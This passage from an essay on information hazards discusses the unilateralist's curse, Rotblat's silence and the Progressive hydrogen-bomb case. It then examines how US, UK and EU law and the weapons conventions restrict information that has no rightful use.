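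The holders could go further and require unanimity, perhaps by each keeping only part of the instructions. The chance that all five wrongly agree to publish is then one in 100,000. But if publishing would be right, and each holder has a 10% chance of failing to see that, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. For the life-ending method, the risk of wrongly blocking publication seems worth taking, because a group that wrongly keeps silent can reconsider later.

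One objection to conformity is that it would have silenced people who were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures, and that a vote might have included outsiders. They add that when people were too deferential, the curse may have done some good by counteracting their deference. The reply about outsiders is the strongest, because officials who are hiding their own failures are poor judges of whether the public should know. It does little to help someone who wants to publish the life-ending method, since outsiders would vote against that too.

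Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if rivals would not, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies. Publishing the life-ending method probably fits all three categories, and no later trial would catch the mistake.

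### Telling no one and destroying the record

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

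A promise to stay silent therefore protects the world only until the person who made it changes their mind. Someone who finds the life-ending method might go further and destroy the notes, samples and files. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result. Nobody knows how often this happens, because researchers who destroy everything leave no evidence of it.

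Destroying the record works best against a data hazard. If the method depends on thousands of measurements, the finder will soon forget most of them. Destroying the record would have done little in Rotblat's case, because he could remember the idea and other physicists were finding it too.

If the finder destroys the notes, nobody can use them to build a defence if somebody else finds the method, or to check whether the method would have worked. The finder has to weigh that loss against the risk of keeping them. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone steals the notes, the chance over 50 years is about 5%. That might be acceptable if the notes could lead to an antidote and rediscovery was likely. If no defence seems possible and nobody else is close to finding the method, 5% is far too high a risk for notes that no one needs.

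Destroying the only copy is also a decision one person can impose on everyone else. If five people share the record, the most pessimistic of them can destroy it alone, so they should all agree before anyone does, just as they should before publishing. A sole finder can't consult anyone without revealing at least that there is something to hide, but can still imagine how other sensible people would vote. If there is no prospect of a defence, most would surely vote to destroy the record.

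The finder should also avoid drawing attention to the discovery. A scientist who burns notebooks and resigns in horror shows rivals where to look. It would be safer to let colleagues think the project had failed and to move on to something dull. This would deceive the project's funders, but an honest final report could get them killed.

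## How law treats information with no rightful use

Advice to burn notebooks will not stop someone who wants to publish what they found. Governments deal with such people by law, and these laws are a fair test of whether people in practice accept that information must be kept from spreading if every use of it is wrong. Legislators and judges know that a rule against dangerous information will also bind honest journalists and scientists, so they have to decide exactly what they object to. If they accepted Müller's rule as it stands, some laws would restrict information simply because every use of it is wrong. A few laws come close, but each has a further requirement.

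### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive* called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The managing editor sent a copy to the US Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act that covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. They offered to help rewrite the secret parts so the rest could appear. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued.

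Judge Robert Warren decided *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The magazine's main defence was that the information in Morland's article was already public, so any other country could find it too. Warren disagreed because the article contained essential concepts that he could not find in public sources. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, had sworn that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew these concepts.

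Warren also thought that a skilled person can create something new by selecting and combining public facts. The physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life*, a magazine anyone could buy. Very few readers could have done the calculation.

Warren did not think the article would help anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. In the late 1930s, French physicists working on the chain reaction failed to fully account for neutrons from one fission causing others, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Some 26 years after the first hydrogen bomb explosion, only five countries had the bomb, so Warren doubted that the secret was as easy to find as the magazine claimed.

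Morland argued that citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. Warren found "no plausible reason" why they needed technical details for that. This seems right, because people can argue about whether their country should have hydrogen bombs if they know what the bombs do and who has them.

The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, had a better argument. He wanted to show that secrecy did not protect the country, and the article was his evidence, since Morland had no access to secrets and had still worked out how the bomb operates. But Knoll no longer had to print the technical parts to prove his point, because the government had told everyone, by suing, that Morland was on the right track.

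Warren was reluctant to settle the matter himself. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court compromise and warned that a technology such as genetic engineering might one day raise the same problem. So he offered both sides a panel of five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media. They did not reach an agreement, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the restricted material. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

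### The disparity of risk

Warren argued mainly by comparing two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and nobody could correct that. He called this the "disparity of risk". He added that people cannot enjoy free speech unless they are alive.

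Warren argued from catastrophic knowledge, and he had the power to act on his argument. He did not infer that the information must be kept from spreading because its use is always wrong. He never claimed that every use of a hydrogen bomb would be wrong, and he could hardly have done so while granting the request of a government that owned thousands of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to disclose Restricted Data if they have reason to believe that disclosure will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, but it leaves the United States free to use the same data.

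The argument is weak because it leaves out probability. A court can lift an injunction but can't reverse a death, and this is true whenever a publication carries any risk to life, however small, so a judge could use the same argument to stop the chemist from publishing a better recipe for glue.

Warren therefore needed some idea of how much danger the article added, and his own findings suggest it was not much. The article could lead to everyone's death only if a country with the necessary industry got the bomb sooner because of it, used the bomb in the time gained, and started a war that killed everyone. If the chances of these steps were one in ten, one in a hundred and one in a hundred, the overall risk would be one in 100,000. With about 4.4 billion people alive in 1979, the expected loss would be 44,000 lives, more than enough to justify cutting a few technical passages. If each chance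 were a hundred times smaller, the expected loss would be less than one life, and the magazine would have a strong case.

Warren's decision may have been right, but the disparity of risk alone could not establish this. The decision was easier to defend because the government wanted to cut only certain technical passages from the article. Still, hydrogen bomb designs are a poor example of catastrophic knowledge, because only a few governments could obtain the means to carry them out.

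### How the secret came out

The injunction lasted about six months. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published the letter and several others threatened to. The government gave up, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979.

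The case shows how hard it is to keep a secret by silencing one publisher when other people can work it out. The lawsuit probably made the secret harder to keep, since it gave physicists and amateurs a reason to look for it. The Argonne letter also supports Morland's claim that his material was public, although Warren could have answered that a list of which public sources to trust is itself valuable information.

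None of this refutes the argument from catastrophic knowledge, since information can be dangerous even when attempts to contain it fail. No nuclear war has followed the article, but that doesn't refute the argument either, because if the article created a risk of one in 100,000, the most likely result was that nothing would happen.

An injunction might work better against someone who has found the life-ending method alone, because nobody else could explain it to a senator. But a trial would spread the method among lawyers, expert witnesses and court staff. In the *Progressive* case, officials tried to limit this kind of spread so strictly that when the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, his written answer was classified and the defendants were not allowed to read it.

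### Volokh's three exceptions

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2005) looks for a rule that would cover information about hydrogen bombs and much else. He considers any communication that makes a crime or similar harm easier or safer to commit, whether or not the speaker wants that. This includes bomb manuals, but also articles about software flaws, realistic crime novels and a newspaper report that names a witness. Like Scanlon, he separates speech that gives people the means to do wrong from speech that gives them reasons to do it.

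Volokh thinks courts should consider these cases together. It is tempting to ban a murder manual because its publisher knows that some readers may follow it. But the publisher of an article on computer security knows the same thing. He proposes that the US Constitution should protect all such speech, with three exceptions:

- the speaker tells one person or a few people, knowing that they are likely to use the information for crime;
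- the information has almost no lawful value;
- the information can cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it is also valuable for lawful purposes.

The second exception resembles Müller's class of information that nobody should use, but it is far narrower. Volokh's examples are computer passwords and social security numbers, which identify Americans to their government. He doesn't include manuals for contract killers, because some people read them for entertainment, and he counts that as a use as well as following the instructions.

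In that broad sense, even social security numbers could have a lawful use, since someone who finds a leak might publish some of them to prove it exists. Volokh replies that the first few digits would be enough. He also admits that judges might slowly stretch "almost no" lawful uses to cover more and more speech, and that each exception makes the next one easier to argue for. American courts have not always been as protective of speech as he is. He notes that in 1997 an appeals court held that the publisher of a contract-killing manual could be liable for crimes the manual had helped someone commit.

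The third exception is for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. Volokh would let the government forbid scientists to publish certain findings about nuclear or biological weapons, even if they had never worked for the government or promised it secrecy. He expects this to hinder honest research and make it harder for the public to judge whether its defences are adequate. It might even slow defenders more than attackers. He still thinks the exception is worth having, as long as judges openly justify it by the size of the harm. If they justified it instead by saying that scientific speech matters less than political speech, the same reasoning could justify banning much less dangerous speech.

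Volokh's version of the argument from catastrophic knowledge is more careful than Warren's, but it also leaves out probability, because he thinks courts cannot estimate it well enough. Suppose a bomb manual leads to ten extra deaths a year, while a biology paper has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping someone kill 50,000 people. The paper's expected toll is 0.05 deaths a year, and the manual's is 200 times higher. Yet Volokh's rule lets the government ban the paper but not the manual.

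Volokh can defend this threshold because he is trying to design an exception that will not grow. He accepts that protecting free speech slightly raises the risk of murder, and almost nobody will confuse a plague with an ordinary crime. This is a good reason for judges to use his threshold, but it should not much reassure an author who can foresee ten deaths a year. Volokh himself says that people may have a right to publish something and still conclude that they ought not to.

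He is also unsure that Morland's article was very dangerous. A country with the industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably has scientists who can work out the design. This is a much better reason to doubt Warren's decision than the fact that the secret came out.

### Teaching someone to make a bomb

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Joe Biden proposed a law against spreading instructions for making bombs. According to the court in *U.S. v. Coronado*, their first version applied to anyone who intended or knew that the information "will likely be used" for crime. The law Congress passed in 1999, section 842(p) of Title 18 of the United States Code, is narrower. It covers teaching people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on how to do so. But the speaker must intend that someone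 use the information for a federal crime of violence, or know that the particular person receiving it intends to do so.

The difference matters most to people who publish for the general public. Someone who writes a bomb manual may be quite sure that one reader in a million is violent. That might have been enough for a conviction under the first version, but it isn't under the final one if the writer wants nobody hurt and doesn't know which reader is violent.

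The law is easier to apply to a private lesson. Christopher Arthur taught a man known as Buckshot to make explosives, believing that Buckshot meant to use them in a violent crime. Buckshot was an FBI informant. Arthur received 25 years in prison for this and other offences, and argued on appeal that the law covered too much protected speech. In December 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him by two votes to one. Law360's *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction* reports that the majority rejected his argument because Congress had narrowed the law by requiring knowledge.

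The majority also compared Arthur's offence to aiding and abetting, in a passage reprinted on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The main difference is that someone who aids and abets a crime must share the criminal's intention, whereas section 842(p) requires only knowledge of that intention. An example from Volokh's article suggests why this difference may not matter much. A retired burglar tells a friend who is planning a burglary how to open a certain safe, while sincerely urging him not to go through with it. The friend can now open the safe just as easily as if the burglar had wanted a share of the money.

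Section 842(p) would probably not apply to someone who posted the life-ending method online out of vanity. The method could well count as a weapon of mass destruction, but this person doesn't want anyone to use it and doesn't know of a particular reader who will. So a man who explains a small bomb to one known criminal can go to prison, while someone who endangers everybody alive may not have broken this law. This is hard to defend as a moral ranking of the two acts, but it makes more sense as a rule for ordinary explosives, which miners and farmers also need to understand.

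### Advice on abusing children

A British law comes much closer to Müller's principle. Section 69 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes it a crime to possess any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. The maximum sentence is three years. According to the government's *Fact sheet* on the offence, police had found detailed manuals, and a gap in the law appeared to allow people to keep them.

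The prosecution does not have to show that the owner meant to follow the manual or that any child came to harm. The law goes further than Müller, who objects to spreading information but not to having it. It is also narrower than his view, because an "item" must be something that records information. Someone who had memorised the advice and thrown the manual away would no longer be committing this offence.

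The law gives defendants a defence if they can prove one of three things. The first is that they had not read the item and had no reason to suspect what it contained. The second is that they received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The third, and the most important for Müller's argument, is that they had a "legitimate reason" for possessing it. Detectives who need to read such manuals should have no trouble proving this. The law applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and prosecutions need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

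The existing offence doesn't cover guides to making abuse images with AI, because it leaves out images that only look like photographs. Section 75 of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) extends it to advice on creating such images, and section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland. Neither section had taken effect by August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on these changes, argues that the images often show real children and that offenders use them for grooming and blackmail.

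The same Act will make it a crime to make, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating abuse images, which includes a computer program or information in electronic form. The maximum sentence is five years. Parliament in effect tried to decide in advance which reasons are good enough, by listing particular defences, such as investigating crime, rather than including a general defence of legitimate reason. The government can also authorise organisations to hold these programs for testing.

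These laws are the best evidence that lawmakers sometimes accept something like the idea that information must be kept from spreading if using it is always wrong. But the laws concern a very grave wrong against victims who cannot protect themselves, and nobody has passed a similar law against explaining how to cheat at a quiz. They also make exceptions for people who need the information to stop that grave wrong.

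### Equipment for torture and execution

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019) sorts equipment the way Müller sorts information. One list contains goods with "no practical use" except execution, torture or other cruel treatment. Companies may not export or import them. Companies need permission to export goods on another list, which police forces can use properly but could also abuse. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/24* (2025), a notice to British exporters, records that the EU widened both lists from 20 August 2025.

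The "no practical use" test is close to Mill's test for banning poisons, since both depend on what people actually do with a thing. An electric chair would stay on the list even if a philosopher invented a story in which one saves a life.

The Regulation also restricts knowledge. A company or person supplying technical assistance from the EU may not train anyone outside the EU to use goods on the first list. Technical assistance includes instruction, advice and passing on working skills, even by word of mouth. People in the EU may not accept such help from abroad either. These rules apply whether or not the listener is likely to torture anyone, so they closely resemble the means premise, that nobody may supply a means with no rightful use.

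The only exception is for museums. A national authority may allow a company to export a listed item, and to give related technical help, if the sole purpose is to display the item publicly for its historic significance. So the antique dealer with the thumbscrew could apply for a permit. The drafters seem to have noticed that the means premise is too strict and added this exception to fix it.

The Regulation also says that its rules protect public morals and should prevent European businesses from benefiting from trade that promotes or assists torture and executions. This reasoning has little to do with risk and is closer to the complicity premise. A company that trains foreign executioners takes part in something the EU considers wrong, even if the executioners could easily have hired a trainer elsewhere.

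That also explains why the rules on knowledge are narrow. They cover services that people in Europe provide to, or accept from, people outside it, and they do not mention books. A historian who describes how executioners worked is not providing a service to an executioner.

### The weapons conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to use chemical weapons under any circumstances. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and they have agreed that this also rules out using them. If the wrongness of every use were enough reason to keep information from spreading, these treaties ought also to forbid people to spread knowledge of how such weapons work.

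The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention do not ban information about how to make the weapons. Both forbid members to help anyone make them, which would cover advising a foreign weapons programme. But both encourage members to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes, and the chemical convention specifically supports exchanging information about protection against chemical weapons.

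The treaties can forbid every use of the weapons without restricting the knowledge behind them because they define the weapons largely by purpose. A toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if someone holds it for industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. The wrongful purpose is part of the description, as it is in instructions for murder with a kitchen knife, and most of the underlying knowledge is dual-use.

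The treaties do not single out the small part of that knowledge that has no peaceful application. Governments that want to keep it secret have to rely on their own laws or on the judgement of the people who discover it.

### What lawmakers add to the wrong of using

All these laws require something besides the wrongness of carrying out the information:

| Law | What it restricts | What it requires in addition |
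|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosing data on nuclear weapons | Reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Section 842(p) | Teaching people to make or use bombs and similar weapons | Intending a violent crime, or knowing that the learner does |
| UK offence on abuse manuals | Possessing recorded advice | No legitimate reason for having it |
| EU torture-goods regulation | Training people outside the EU | Listed goods with no practical use except execution or cruelty |
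| Weapons conventions | Helping anyone make the weapons | Assistance with a weapon, beyond general knowledge |

Most of these additions make sense on the risk premise. A teacher who knows that a pupil is planning a bombing adds far more danger than one who lectures to engineers. A detective with a legitimate reason brings a benefit that a collector does not. Lawmakers rarely weigh danger against benefit explicitly, but they tend to consider both. The European training ban is the main exception, because it rests partly on a wish to keep Europeans from being complicit in wrongdoing.

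The laws are weaker evidence about what individuals ought to do. Legislators may require proof of intention only to guard against dishonest prosecutors and mistaken juries. Someone who posts the life-ending method may do a terrible wrong without breaking any of these laws.

A law that fits this case would be difficult to write. People have a right to know what their government forbids, so a ban on one method would have to describe it well enough for them to recognise it, and that description might tell a clever reader where to look. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this problem by covering a whole field, so new data about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Doing the same for a method that might come from any branch of science would require keeping all of science secret until an official had read it.
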